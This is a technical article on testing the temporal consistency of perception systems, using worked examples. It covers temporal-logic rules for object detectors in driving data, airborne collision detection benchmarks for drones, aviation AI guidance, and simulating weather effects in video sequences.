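A tester might require that an object detected as a cyclist with high confidence is still classified as a cyclist in each of the next five frames. Before a computer can check this, the tester has to decide what counts as high confidence, how far the confidence may fall afterwards, and whether a missing bounding box breaks the rule. The tester can then write the rule exactly in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A program can check the rule on any recording, often without ground truth.

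### A rule about cyclists

Researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Southern California developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for the output of object detectors. Fainekos, Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, use a cyclist as their example. If an object is a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it should still be a cyclist with a confidence above 0.6 in the next five frames. In TQTL, the rule looks like this:

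- □( x. ∀id@x, ( C(x, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7 ) → □( y. ( x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5 ) → ( C(y, id) = Cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | Always, meaning in this frame and every later one |
| x. | Store the number of the current frame as x |
| ∀id@x | For every object id in frame x |
| C(x, id) and P(x, id) | The class and confidence of object id in frame x |
| ∧ | And |
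| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |

The outer □ covers every possible starting frame x, and the inner □ covers the later frames y. TQTL also has symbols for "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "there is at least one" (∃), "now or at some later point" (◇) and "until" (U).

Older temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as a car's speed and steering angle. The number of objects in a video changes constantly, so TQTL includes the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The rule also depends on each object keeping its identity from frame to frame. Fainekos and colleagues matched the objects by hand in their experiments, so their results don't include errors from an automatic tracker.

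### Checking the rule by hand

A TQTL check produces a number called the quality value, and the rule holds if this number is positive. The calculation works as follows:

- A condition such as P > 0.6 has the value P − 0.6.
- A comparison of classes has the value +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false. A missing object also gives −∞.
- "And" takes the smallest value, "or" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.
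- "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of −A and B.
- "Always" and "for every object" take the smallest value over all frames or objects.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, list the output of a detector called SqueezeDet for six frames from KITTI, a German driving dataset. These are the entries for object 2, with the value of the condition "cyclist with a confidence above 0.6" in the last column:

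| Frame | Class | Confidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | −∞ |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | −∞ |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 0.02 |

In frame 0, the object is a cyclist with a confidence of 0.75, so the "if" part has the value 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. The "then" part takes the smallest value in the last column, −∞. The rule's value for this starting frame is therefore max(−0.05, −∞) = −0.05. The other starting frames all give positive values, because the object is either not a cyclist or has a confidence below 0.7. The smallest value overall is −0.05, so the detector broke the rule.

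The sign of the result is more useful than its size. The result is only slightly negative here because a first confidence of 0.70 would have been too low to trigger the rule, even though the object changed class four times in a fifth of a second. If the first confidence had been 0.95, the same changes would have given −0.25. To judge how serious the violations are, a tester should count the affected frames separately.

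### Comparing detectors without labels

Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, used a similar rule to compare two detectors on ten unlabelled YouTube dashcam clips, each showing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. If a detector found a person with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence had to stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. The detectors were YOLO and IA-YOLO, which first adjusts the image, for example by removing fog.

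| Clips | Quality value for YOLO | Quality value for IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog (4) | −0.25 in all four | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Night (6) | −0.25 in two, 0.07 to 0.29 in the others | 0.18 to 0.58 |

With a threshold of 0.25, a value of −0.25 corresponds to a confidence of zero, so YOLO probably did not detect the pedestrian at all in at least one frame of each failed clip. The value would be the same whether it missed the pedestrian in one frame or four. IA-YOLO passed on all ten clips, although the paper's conclusion mentions cases where it failed to detect a pedestrian with the required confidence in one of several consecutive frames.

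The experiment shows that a rule can rank detectors without labels. However, a steady false detection would also pass, so the experiment can't confirm that IA-YOLO's boxes were on real pedestrians. Mallick and colleagues chose the low thresholds partly to allow for the detectors' weaker performance in bad conditions, so a pass doesn't mean the output was good enough for driving.

### Rules about regions

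TQTL can compare classes and confidences, but it has no operators for overlap between regions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added such operators in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). A tester can use STPL to form the intersection or union of two regions, measure areas and distances, and compare an object's box in one frame with any box in another. The regions can be boxes in an image or volumes in 3D.

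One STPL rule requires that an object's later box overlaps its first box by at least 10% of the later box's area for three frames:

- Area( σ(id₁) ⊓ σ(id₂) ) ≥ 0.1 × Area( σ(id₂) )

Here σ is the region an object occupies, ⊓ is the intersection, id₁ is the object in its first frame, and id₂ is the same object in a later frame. The box of object 2 covers pixels 479 to 690 horizontally and 124 to 382 vertically in frame 0, and 493 to 705 and 111 to 380 in frame 3. The boxes share 197 × 256 = 50,432 pixels, which is 88% of the later box, so the box stayed almost still while its class kept changing.

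Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote this rule for cars, but applying it to every object also exposes errors in the identities. Object 3 is a pedestrian whose box starts at pixel 522 in frame 0 and at pixel 877 in frame 1. The two boxes don't overlap, so either a person jumped 355 pixels in 0.04 seconds or the identity moved to someone else. In the table, object 4 has a box in nearly the same place as the second one in frame 0, which confirms that the identity moved. Object 2 has a similar problem in frame 4, where its number moves to a narrower box inside the cyclist's previous box. Even without frame 4, object 2 breaks the cyclist rule, because its confidence fell too low in frame 1 and its class changed in frame 2.

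### Violations in real driving data

Fainekos and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on a KITTI recording of a car following a cyclist and checked the output against the cyclist rule. The output failed because the detector reported a pedestrian instead of a cyclist at the cyclist's position in frames 84 and 85. It passed a looser rule that also accepts a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.6 if the centre of the new box is within 40 pixels of the centre of the cyclist's original box. The looser rule is suitable only if the prediction module can tolerate a change of class. The software in the 2018 Uber crash could not, because it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed.

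Testers can also use rules to find errors in a dataset's labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote an STPL rule for objects that suddenly disappear. If a detector was confident about an object far from the edge of the image, and the object is missing from the next frame, the rule requires that another object hid it. They used this rule to check the "largely occluded" labels in KITTI's tracking data and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames where a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame. Human annotators assigned these labels, and testers use them as ground truth.

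In one nuScenes frame, a car visible in the camera image had no label because no lidar points had landed on it. It had a label in the next frame. A rule that a car ahead must also have existed in the previous frame exposes the missing label, but it would also raise a false alarm for a car that has just come out from behind a truck.

### The cost of checking

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula is PSPACE-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the size of the problem. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a large group of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time. In these formulas, no part that stores a new frame number uses a variable stored earlier.

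The TQTL version of the cyclist rule doesn't meet this condition, because it stores y and then compares y with x. In STPL, the tester can write the time limit as F − x ≤ 5, where F is always the current frame number. The rule then needs only one stored frame, so it belongs to the group that takes less computation to check. Two formulas with the same meaning can therefore differ greatly in how much computation they need.

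*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much computation it took to check two rules while a simulated car was driving. One rule requires any object well inside the image with a confidence above 0.8 to have also been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The other requires an object's boxes in neighbouring frames to overlap by at least 30%.

| Objects | Rule on earlier detection | Rule on overlap |
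|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 10 frames per second, even the slowest check takes less than 1% of the time between frames. But doubling the number of objects from 5 to 10 made the checks 27 to 39 times slower, and the experiment didn't include busier streets.

A check in a moving car also has to wait for the frames it needs. At 10 frames per second, a program cannot confirm that the five-frame rule was met until half a second after it detects a cyclist. Both PerceMon rules avoid this delay by looking back one frame.

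### Programmed assertions and learned checks

A tester can also write a rule as a few lines of ordinary code. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) defines a model assertion as any function of a model's inputs and outputs that indicates when an error may be occurring. One of its examples raises an alarm when an object in a video rapidly changes class. Assertions can find errors the model makes with high confidence, which checking the confidence score alone would miss.

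An assertion about flicker could flag objects that disappear and return within 0.3 seconds, and one about implausible appearance could flag objects that exist for less than 0.3 seconds in the middle of the image. For the three detectors that each find a pedestrian in six of ten frames, the flicker assertion flags all four of detector A's gaps but not detector B's 0.4-second gap, which is worse for the driver. Raising the limit to 0.5 seconds would catch that gap, but would also flag more people who really were hidden for a moment.

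The same paper uses failed assertions to improve models. When outputs for the same object disagree, a program proposes a corrected label, for example the class the object has in most frames, and engineers retrain the model on these labels. This raised model quality by up to 46% relative to the original scores. The method could teach a model the wrong class if that class is the most common in the track.

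Some monitors learn the expected patterns from data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one for objects that move periodically, such as parts on a production line. It estimates how likely a box is to be in a given place at a given time and discards improbable detections. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on successive images from cameras with overlapping views to detect deliberately manipulated images. With a learned check, testers don't have to write rules, but an alarm is harder to explain than a broken rule. The check may also flag normal scenes that were rare in its training data.

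### Comparing modules over time

When a camera and a lidar give conflicting results about an object, a rule can show that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) addresses this problem with a method for finding faulty processors that computer scientists have studied since the late 1960s. Its diagnostic graph contains the modules and the tests that compare them, and the pattern of test results is called the syndrome. A system is t-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the faulty modules when there are at most t of them.

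A temporal diagnostic graph, as used in the PerSyS monitor, combines the graphs for several moments and can add tests between them. Suppose a lidar detector and a camera detector report the position of the same car in two consecutive frames, and each test checks whether two reports fit together:

| Test | Camera wrong in the second frame only | Camera wrong in both frames |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera, first frame | Agree | Disagree |
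| Lidar and camera, second frame | Disagree | Disagree |
| Lidar, first and second frame | Agree | Agree |
| Camera, first and second frame | Disagree | Agree |

An engineer can't tell from the second frame alone which detector was wrong. If the camera was wrong only in that frame, comparing the two frames identifies it as the source of the error, assuming that only one of the four reports is faulty. If the camera made the same error in both frames, the results would look the same as if the lidar had been wrong in both, and the engineer would need a third source, such as radar.

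*Monitoring of Perception Systems*, a 2022 paper on the same method, proves that adding more moments in this way never makes faults harder to identify. How much it helps depends on how many modules observe the same things and how well the tests compare them.

### Checking motion against class

An object's motion can contradict its class. If a track labelled "pedestrian" moves at 15 metres per second, either the label or the speed is wrong. PercepGuard uses this comparison to look for misclassified objects. The comparison is only a plausibility check, because many classes can move in the same way. Neither a standing pedestrian nor a lamp post moves, and a slow cyclist moves much like someone pushing a bicycle.

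An object's motion can also suggest that the object doesn't exist. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) deals with attacks that make a lidar detect a car that isn't there. Its monitor compares the detected objects with those expected from earlier movement. The paper reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for fake cars, at 41 checks per second. A false detection that moves like a real car is harder to find this way.

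### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as expected. This requires no labels. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a video played backwards, in which an object recognition system should detect the same objects as in the original. A single-frame detector passes this test automatically, but a system with memory may fail for a good reason. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, a tracker can keep reporting her. In the reversed video, she starts behind the van, so the tracker can't detect her until she comes out.

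The expected relation has similar limits for other changes to a sequence:

| Change | Expected output | Where the relation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror every image | Mirrored boxes, reversed sideways speeds, same classes and identities | Text and arrows on signs, and traffic that now drives on the other side of the road |
| Slow to half speed by doubling the time between frames | Same boxes and identities, half the speeds, a quarter of the accelerations | Trackers with time limits, and models that recognise people by how they walk |
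| Thin out by removing every second frame | Same boxes, identities and speeds in the remaining frames, within a tolerance | Time until first detection, very fast objects, and models trained on a fixed frame rate |

When a tester mirrors the images left to right, a box from pixel 900 to 940 in an image 1,920 pixels wide should move to 980 to 1,020. The tester must also mirror the map, swap the left and right cameras, and reverse the sign of the yaw rate. If the tester forgets the yaw rate, parked cars seem to slide sideways whenever the test car turns, even though the system is working correctly.

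A tester who slows a clip to half speed by changing its timestamps also has to halve the car's own speed and yaw rate, and any speeds measured by radar. Even then, a tracker may correctly behave differently on the slowed clip. For example, if it keeps undetected objects for half a second, it can keep an object through four missed frames at 10 frames per second, because they last 0.4 seconds. In the slowed clip they last 0.8 seconds, so the tracker drops the object. Showing every frame twice at the original frame rate is a poor substitute for changing the timestamps, because objects then alternately stop and jump.

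Thinning out a sequence from 10 to 5 frames per second changes how quickly a tracker can report a new object. If it needs three detections, it reports the object 0.2 seconds after the first detection at 10 frames per second but 0.4 seconds after it at 5, so the tester shouldn't expect the same delay. The tracker can also lose the identity of a fast object. A box 40 pixels wide that moves at 300 pixels per second overlaps its previous position by 10 pixels at 10 frames per second and not at all at 5. Whether losing the object counts as a fault depends on the lowest frame rate at which the system has to work.

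Researchers also use metamorphic tests for the stage after perception. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) applies them to models that predict where people will walk.

### Thresholds and consistent errors

All these rules depend on limits that someone has to choose. The six KITTI frames fail both the original cyclist rule and the looser one that accepts a nearby pedestrian. They pass the looser rule, with a quality value of 0.07, if the tester lowers its required confidence from 0.6 to 0.5. The tester can't determine from the recording which limit is right. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a project poster on this research, lists similar open questions, such as how many frames a misclassification may last and how long a system should track a hidden object. A tester can look for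 answers by adding errors of different lengths to the input of the prediction and planning modules.

A detector that makes consistent errors passes these rules, just as it gets good stability scores. The cyclist rule never applies to a detector that labels every cyclist a pedestrian, or to one whose confidence never exceeds 0.7. Mirroring the images doesn't reveal a mistake that the detector makes in both versions. A test report should therefore state how often each rule applied. If a clip contains 20 cyclists and the rule applied to three, the pass covers only those three. Counting all 20 still requires labels or another sensor.

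## What changes when the system flies?

If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed and are going to collide, the direction from one to the other stays the same until they hit. Pilots call this constant bearing. It follows from how the relative position changes over time:

- p(t) = −v × (T − t)

Here p is the other aircraft's position relative to the camera, v is its velocity relative to the camera, and T is the time of the collision. As time t approaches T, p gets shorter but keeps its direction. Once the tester has corrected for the camera's rotation, the other aircraft stays in one place in the view and only its apparent size increases.

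The same geometry applies on the road, but there the background is close enough to shift behind a pedestrian on a collision course. The background behind an aircraft is often only sky, cloud or a distant horizon, which doesn't move in the image either, so a test based on movement across the background would miss the aircraft.

### Growth of a tenth of a pixel

Suppose an aircraft 10 metres wide is 2 km away and closing at 100 metres per second. If each pixel of the camera covers 0.25 milliradians, the aircraft is 20 pixels wide:

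| Time to collision | Distance | Width in the image | Growth in the next 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2,000 m | 20 px | 0.1 px |
| 15 s | 1,500 m | 27 px | 0.2 px |
| 10 s | 1,000 m | 40 px | 0.4 px |
| 5 s | 500 m | 80 px | 1.6 px |
| 2 s | 200 m | 200 px | 10.5 px |

The aircraft on a collision course takes ten seconds to double in width, which leaves only ten seconds before impact. An aircraft that will pass 100 metres to one side is much easier to notice, because at 2 km it drifts across the image at 10 pixels per second. A detector that relies on movement may therefore miss the aircraft that will collide, even if it finds the one that will pass safely.

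Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, describe a camera system for drones that estimates the time left from the growth of the box around the other aircraft:

- time left = (t₂ − t₁) / ( √(a₂/a₁) − 1 )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the areas of the box at times t₁ and t₂. In the example, the width doubles in ten seconds, so the square root is 2 and the formula gives the correct ten seconds. The next table shows what happens if the first box is exact and the second, with its shape unchanged, is half a pixel too wide or too narrow:

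| Time between the two boxes | True time left | Estimate, box too wide | Estimate, box too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.9 s | 3.3 s | None, the aircraft seems to recede |
| 1 s | 19 s | 12.9 s | 36.2 s |
| 5 s | 15 s | 14.0 s | 16.2 s |
| 10 s | 10 s | 9.8 s | 10.3 s |

Neighbouring frames contain almost no information about whether the aircraft is approaching, but five seconds of data are enough for a usable estimate. So a clip for this kind of test has to be much longer than the three frames that worked best for the segmentation networks on city streets.

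### Recording a collision course

Two aircraft can't safely fly at each other to produce test data. For *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, Martin, Riseley and Ford (2021) replaced one of them with a camera on the ground. They put the camera under the approach path at Archerfield Airport in Australia and filmed a twin-engined Partenavia P68 as it flew towards and over the camera. The dataset has 15 sequences with 55,521 images in total. Each sequence begins before the aircraft is visible, and eight also show other aircraft.

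Martin and colleagues expect such data to cause failures in frame differencing, which subtracts one image from the next so that only moving things remain, and in models trained only on moving targets. Motion is still a popular cue for detecting small aircraft. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Real Time and Lightweight Method for Tiny Airborne Object Detection*, find tiny objects by looking for movement that doesn't match the background, but constant bearing removes that cue.

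The detector that Martin and colleagues tested accumulates weak evidence over many frames. On the seven sequences with a single aircraft, it first detected the P68 at an average of 1,635 metres without a false alarm. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the detection thresholds on the same recordings. The camera stood on a tripod, so the dataset can't be used to test how well the detector works from a moving aircraft.

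Some of the sequences show why a vanishing detection isn't always flicker. In one, the aircraft first appears as flashing lights in haze, so a detector that reports it intermittently may be accurately reporting what is visible.

### Scoring whole encounters

The largest test of this kind comes from Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery business. Its Airborne Object Tracking (AOT) dataset contains 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, at ten frames per second. The sequences total 164 hours and more than 5.9 million images, over half of which show no airborne objects.

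Two aircraft with cameras and satellite positioning flew planned encounters at closing speeds of up to 70 metres per second. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, the page for a 2021 competition on this data, estimates that 55% of the planned encounters would count as potential collisions or close encounters. Sequences from the same day are either all in the training data or all in the test data, so a model can't score well by memorising that day's sky.

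The main score was the share of encounters that a system detected. An encounter is a stretch of at least three seconds in which one planned aircraft is visible and within a set range, which was 700 metres in the list of encounters supplied for training. A system detects it under these rules:

- It tracks the aircraft for at least three seconds during the encounter.
- It completes those three seconds before the aircraft comes within 300 metres, or within the first three seconds of the encounter.

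An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second takes 5.7 seconds to get from 700 to 300 metres away. The system must track it for the last three of those seconds, which leaves 2.7 seconds to find it. At 300 metres, about 4.3 seconds remain before a collision.

Every track with at least one false detection counted as one false alarm, however long it lasted, because the drone would begin an unnecessary manoeuvre only once. Entries with more than 0.5 false alarms per hour could not be ranked. A second contest scored the same kind of output frame by frame and allowed 0.0005 false boxes per image, which is 18 per hour at this frame rate.

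In AIcrowd's final ranking, the winning entry, by Dmytro Poplavskiy, detected 95.1% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms per hour. These rates are consistent with 98 detections in 103 encounters and four false alarms in about 13 hours. The runner-up detected 83.5% of encounters.

Several entries appear on both of AIcrowd's unranked lists, which makes it possible to compare the two ways of scoring:

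| Entry | Encounters detected | False alarms per hour | Aircraft detected, frame by frame | False boxes per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153579 (also by Poplavskiy) | 91.3% | 0.23 | 85.2% | 0.04 |
| 153739 | 84.5% | 0.53 | 80.8% | 0.93 |
| 153438 | 83.5% | 0.46 | 80.3% | 0.37 |
| Baseline from the organisers | 72.8% | 0.61 | 67.8% | 0.53 |
| 147586 | 43.7% | 0.30 | 41.2% | 0.17 |

Both detection scores ranked the entries in the same order, so the frame-by-frame score was a good guide to which system detects more encounters. It was a worse guide to false alarms. The baseline produced 43% fewer false boxes than entry 153739 but raised more alarms, because its false boxes were spread over more tracks.

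Frame-by-frame recall can also be low when a system detects nearly every encounter. Ghosh and colleagues evaluated AirTrack on AOT recordings and their own flights, and it found the aircraft in 46% of frames but detected 96% of encounters. In many of the missed frames, the aircraft was still too far away to matter, and recall within 700 metres was above 95%. When the researchers added a second network to reject false detections, recall fell by 1.4 percentage points while encounter detection rose by 1.0. These results aren't comparable with the competition's because Ghosh and colleagues required three seconds of tracking before the aircraft came within 610 metres, and their system produced 1.8 false boxes per 1,000 images, more than three times the competition's limit.

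A tester can't use AOT's labels to check whether a system correctly measures how the smallest aircraft grow in the image. The organisers could not draw tight boxes around these aircraft, so they marked them using circles with a fixed radius of 3 or 8 pixels. For the planned aircraft, the tester can instead compare the system's estimates with the distances AOT provides from satellite positioning.

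*AVOIDDS* (2023) adds a closed-loop test of whether the aircraft would have avoided a collision, which neither kind of score shows. Its simulator takes pairs of flight paths from a statistical model of close encounters, runs a detector to find the other aircraft, and counts how many encounters end in a near mid-air collision. The benchmark also reports precision, recall and mAP on single images.

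### Rotation, vibration and empty sky

When the aircraft carrying the camera turns, the whole image shifts far more than an approaching aircraft grows. With the camera from the example, turning at one degree per second moves everything near the centre by 7 pixels in a tenth of a second, which is 70 times the growth of an approaching aircraft at 2 km. At 31.5 degrees per second, a rate that Ghosh and colleagues list for one class of small drone, the shift is 220 pixels per frame. A test that requires boxes in neighbouring frames to overlap would then fail a correct system.

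A tester can subtract the rotation using gyroscope readings, but the camera and gyroscope clocks have to match. At 31.5 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond difference between them leaves an error of 22 pixels. AIcrowd's list of the released AOT data includes video, distances and bounding boxes but no gyroscope readings, so anyone using the data has to estimate the rotation from the images.

AirTrack aligns two frames by estimating the optical flow between them. It uses only the lower middle part of the image, because the sky has too little texture. In a steep turn, part of that area may show sky. AOT includes turns with 60 degrees of bank, so results for banked and level flight belong in separate rows of a test report.

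Vibration causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. A shake of 0.05 degrees moves the image by 3.5 pixels. Vibration moves every object equally, whereas box jitter affects one object at a time, so a tester can tell the two apart if the frame shows a horizon or some ground. If the frame shows only one aircraft in a clear sky, the tester needs a motion sensor to tell them apart.

Testers of cars can check ego-motion against poles and parked cars, but a drone in open air has no such objects nearby. Clouds and the horizon are good references for rotation, but they can't be used to check speed because they are too far away for the drone's travel to shift them visibly. The ground ahead is little better. If a drone flies level at 15 metres per second and 150 metres above the ground, a point on the ground 3 km ahead moves by about one pixel per second in the example camera. The reference speed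 therefore has to come from satellite positioning or a downward-facing camera.

Drone footage of the ground has plenty of texture, but *VisDrone-MOT2021* (2021), a tracking competition, lists fast camera movement and large changes in viewpoint and scale as particular difficulties. A parked car appears one-fifth as long from 100 metres as it does from 20 metres.

### Runways

An aircraft on a straight, steady approach is on a collision course with the touchdown point, so that point stays at the same place in the view while the runway grows around it. Other instruments measure the aircraft's speed, and the estimated distance to the runway has to fall at that speed, so a tester can check the estimates without labels.

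For example, an aircraft might be 3 km from a runway 45 metres wide and approaching at 70 metres per second. At 0.25 milliradians per pixel, the near end of the runway is 60 pixels wide in the image, and one second later it should be 61.4 pixels wide. If the system measures the second width one pixel too narrow, the estimated distance falls by only 22 metres instead of 70. After ten seconds, the same error changes the estimated fall from 700 metres to 670. A 5% tolerance on the change in distance is therefore reasonable over ten seconds but far too strict over one.

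This comparison can catch some steady errors. If the runway is 60 metres wide but the system assumes 45, every distance estimate is 25% too short. The estimates look smooth, but the runway seems to approach at 52.5 metres per second instead of 70. The comparison would miss a constant error in distance, such as 100 metres too far in every frame. It would also miss a system that has locked on to the wrong one of two parallel runways, because both move through the view in nearly the same way. But if the system switches between runways 400 metres apart, the aircraft's estimated position jumps sideways by 400 metres in one frame.

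Public data for such tests is limited. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a runway detection dataset of mostly synthetic images, with some hand-labelled images from real landing footage. It also includes the program that generates the synthetic images and uses geometry to label the runway corners. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the data to hundreds of airports with several runways and more precisely defines the cone of positions from which an aircraft may approach.

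A cone determines which views belong in a test, but not their order or timing. Before using such images to measure output consistency, a tester has to confirm that they follow a single approach at known intervals. Images in order can still be too far apart in time. *UAVDB* (2024) describes one collection of sequential aircraft images as unsuitable for tracking because the source video's frame rate is too low. With LARD's generator, a tester could render positions along one approach at ten frames per second and get exact labels, but the images would lack vibration and changes in exposure unless someone added them.

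### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looked at how a detector's errors pass through a tracker, working with Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, on a system that detects other aircraft with cameras. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), covers "Integration with filtering/tracking, including categorization of errors and measure of uncertainties" as part of the safety assessment. According to its disclaimer, the report isn't binding advice and creates no expectations about certification.

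EASA is still preparing its formal rules. They build on its earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, according to the terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published a proposal on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation.

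In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". Its list of such evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and representative data, but doesn't mention sequences or errors that persist from frame to frame. A developer could reasonably argue that representative data for a tracker must consist of sequences, but would have to choose the method alone. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

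The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. It is drafting a standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025. In slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists 31 December 2026. The committee has published a taxonomy of AI in aviation, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), but it is "Not intended to provide guidance, objectives, or safety considerations".

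The 2020 edition of ASTM F3442, a standard for small drones, requires a probability of more than 95% that the system is tracking another aircraft at a given range. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to calculate this probability. They used recall over all frames in each range interval and concluded that AirTrack meets the standard for two classes of drone. For one class, they accepted a range of 700 metres, slightly short of the required 703.

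As with pedestrians, recall does not measure how the misses are distributed. Suppose 100 aircraft each appear in 100 frames. Recall is 95% whether the system misses each aircraft in five scattered frames or never detects five of the aircraft at all. Scoring whole encounters, as the AOT competition did, distinguishes the two cases. If the tracker bridges single misses, the system detects all 100 encounters in the first case but only 95 in the second. The system in the second case would still meet a requirement to detect 95% of encounters, so a developer who wants to exclude it has to set a higher requirement.

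## How should rain, fog and other effects be added to a sequence?

Nobody can record the same street in clear weather and again in fog with every car and pedestrian in the same place. Testers therefore take a clear recording, which already has labels, and add the fog with software. Much of that software processes one image at a time, but in a sequence the effect also has to be consistent from frame to frame. Otherwise, the system is tested on conditions that don't occur on real roads.

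An inconsistent effect can make a test too hard in some ways and too easy in others. Suppose a pedestrian 60 metres away walks at 1.4 m/s past a stationary car. With the example camera (focal length 1,000 pixels), she is about 10 pixels wide and moves 23 pixels per second. A real smear on the windscreen 40 pixels wide would hide her completely for about 1.3 seconds, so a tracker that bridges gaps of only half a second would lose her. If the software instead draws the smear at a new random place in every frame, her detections flicker but the tracker never loses her.

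### What each effect moves with

The right behaviour between frames depends on what the effect is attached to:

| Attached to | Effects | From one frame to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Lens or windscreen | Drops, dirt | Stay at the same place in the image and change over seconds |
| Scene | Fog, wet roads, lying snow | Stay at the same place in the world |
| Nothing (falling through the air) | Rain, falling snow | Each particle follows its own path, while rate and wind persist |
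| Sensor | Fixed-pattern noise | Stays on the same pixels |
| Single exposure | Shot noise, motion blur | Noise is new each time, and blur follows the motion in the image |
| Video encoder | Compression errors | Carry over from earlier frames |

Simulating one kind of weather usually means adding several effects. Rain puts drops on the lens, streaks in the air and water on the road, and it makes distant objects hazy, as thin fog does. Words such as "snow" can also be ambiguous. In an example from *Zero-Shot Video Deraining with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), the prompt "snow" made a video model cover the ground with snow, while "snowing" made it show falling flakes.

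### A procedure for one clip

1. **Draw the conditions once.** These include the visibility, the rain rate, the wind, and the positions of drops and dirt. The tester saves them with the clip so that every software version faces the same weather.
2. **Let slow conditions drift smoothly.** Fog thickens over seconds or minutes, so each frame's value should start from the previous one.
3. **Find the depth of every pixel and the camera's position and rotation in each frame.** Effects in the scene and in the air depend on both.
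4. **Render the effects in the order in which light meets them.** Wet or snowy surfaces come first, then fog and falling particles, then drops on the lens, then blur and noise, and finally compression.
5. **Apply the same weather to every camera and lidar.** Fog density, rain rate and wind are common to all of them. Drops and dirt differ from one sensor to the next.
6. **Revise the labels** for objects that the effect has made invisible.
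7. **Watch the result as a video.** Flickering fog is obvious in motion and impossible to see in a single frame.

For step 2, a simple rule pulls the fog density b back towards its average b̄ and adds a small random step:

- b(t+1) = b̄ + 0.99 × ( b(t) − b̄ ) + random step

If the density averages 0.03 per metre and typically changes by 0.0004 from one frame to the next, it mostly stays within about 10% of that average. At 10 frames per second, it takes around ten seconds to drift from one end of this range to the other.

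In step 6, when a car vanishes in fog, it is better to keep its label and identity and mark it as not required than to delete the label. If the tester deletes the label, a system that still detects the car with radar gets a false positive. If the mark depends on a single threshold, such as 5% of the car's original contrast, a slight drift in the fog can switch it on and off from frame to frame. Two thresholds prevent this. For example, the car becomes required when its contrast rises above 6% and stops being required when it falls below 4%.

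Adding weather effects to a recording can't change how people behaved in it. Drivers filmed on a dry day keep their dry-day speeds and distances, so a clip with added fog can test perception but is a poor model of foggy traffic. Testers who don't want to build their own clips can use benchmarks such as RobustSpring and DRIVE-C, which supply degraded sequences.

### Fog

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light scattered from the surroundings. The usual model, Koschmieder's law, combines the two:

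- t = exp(−b × Z)
- observed colour = clear colour × t + fog colour × (1 − t)

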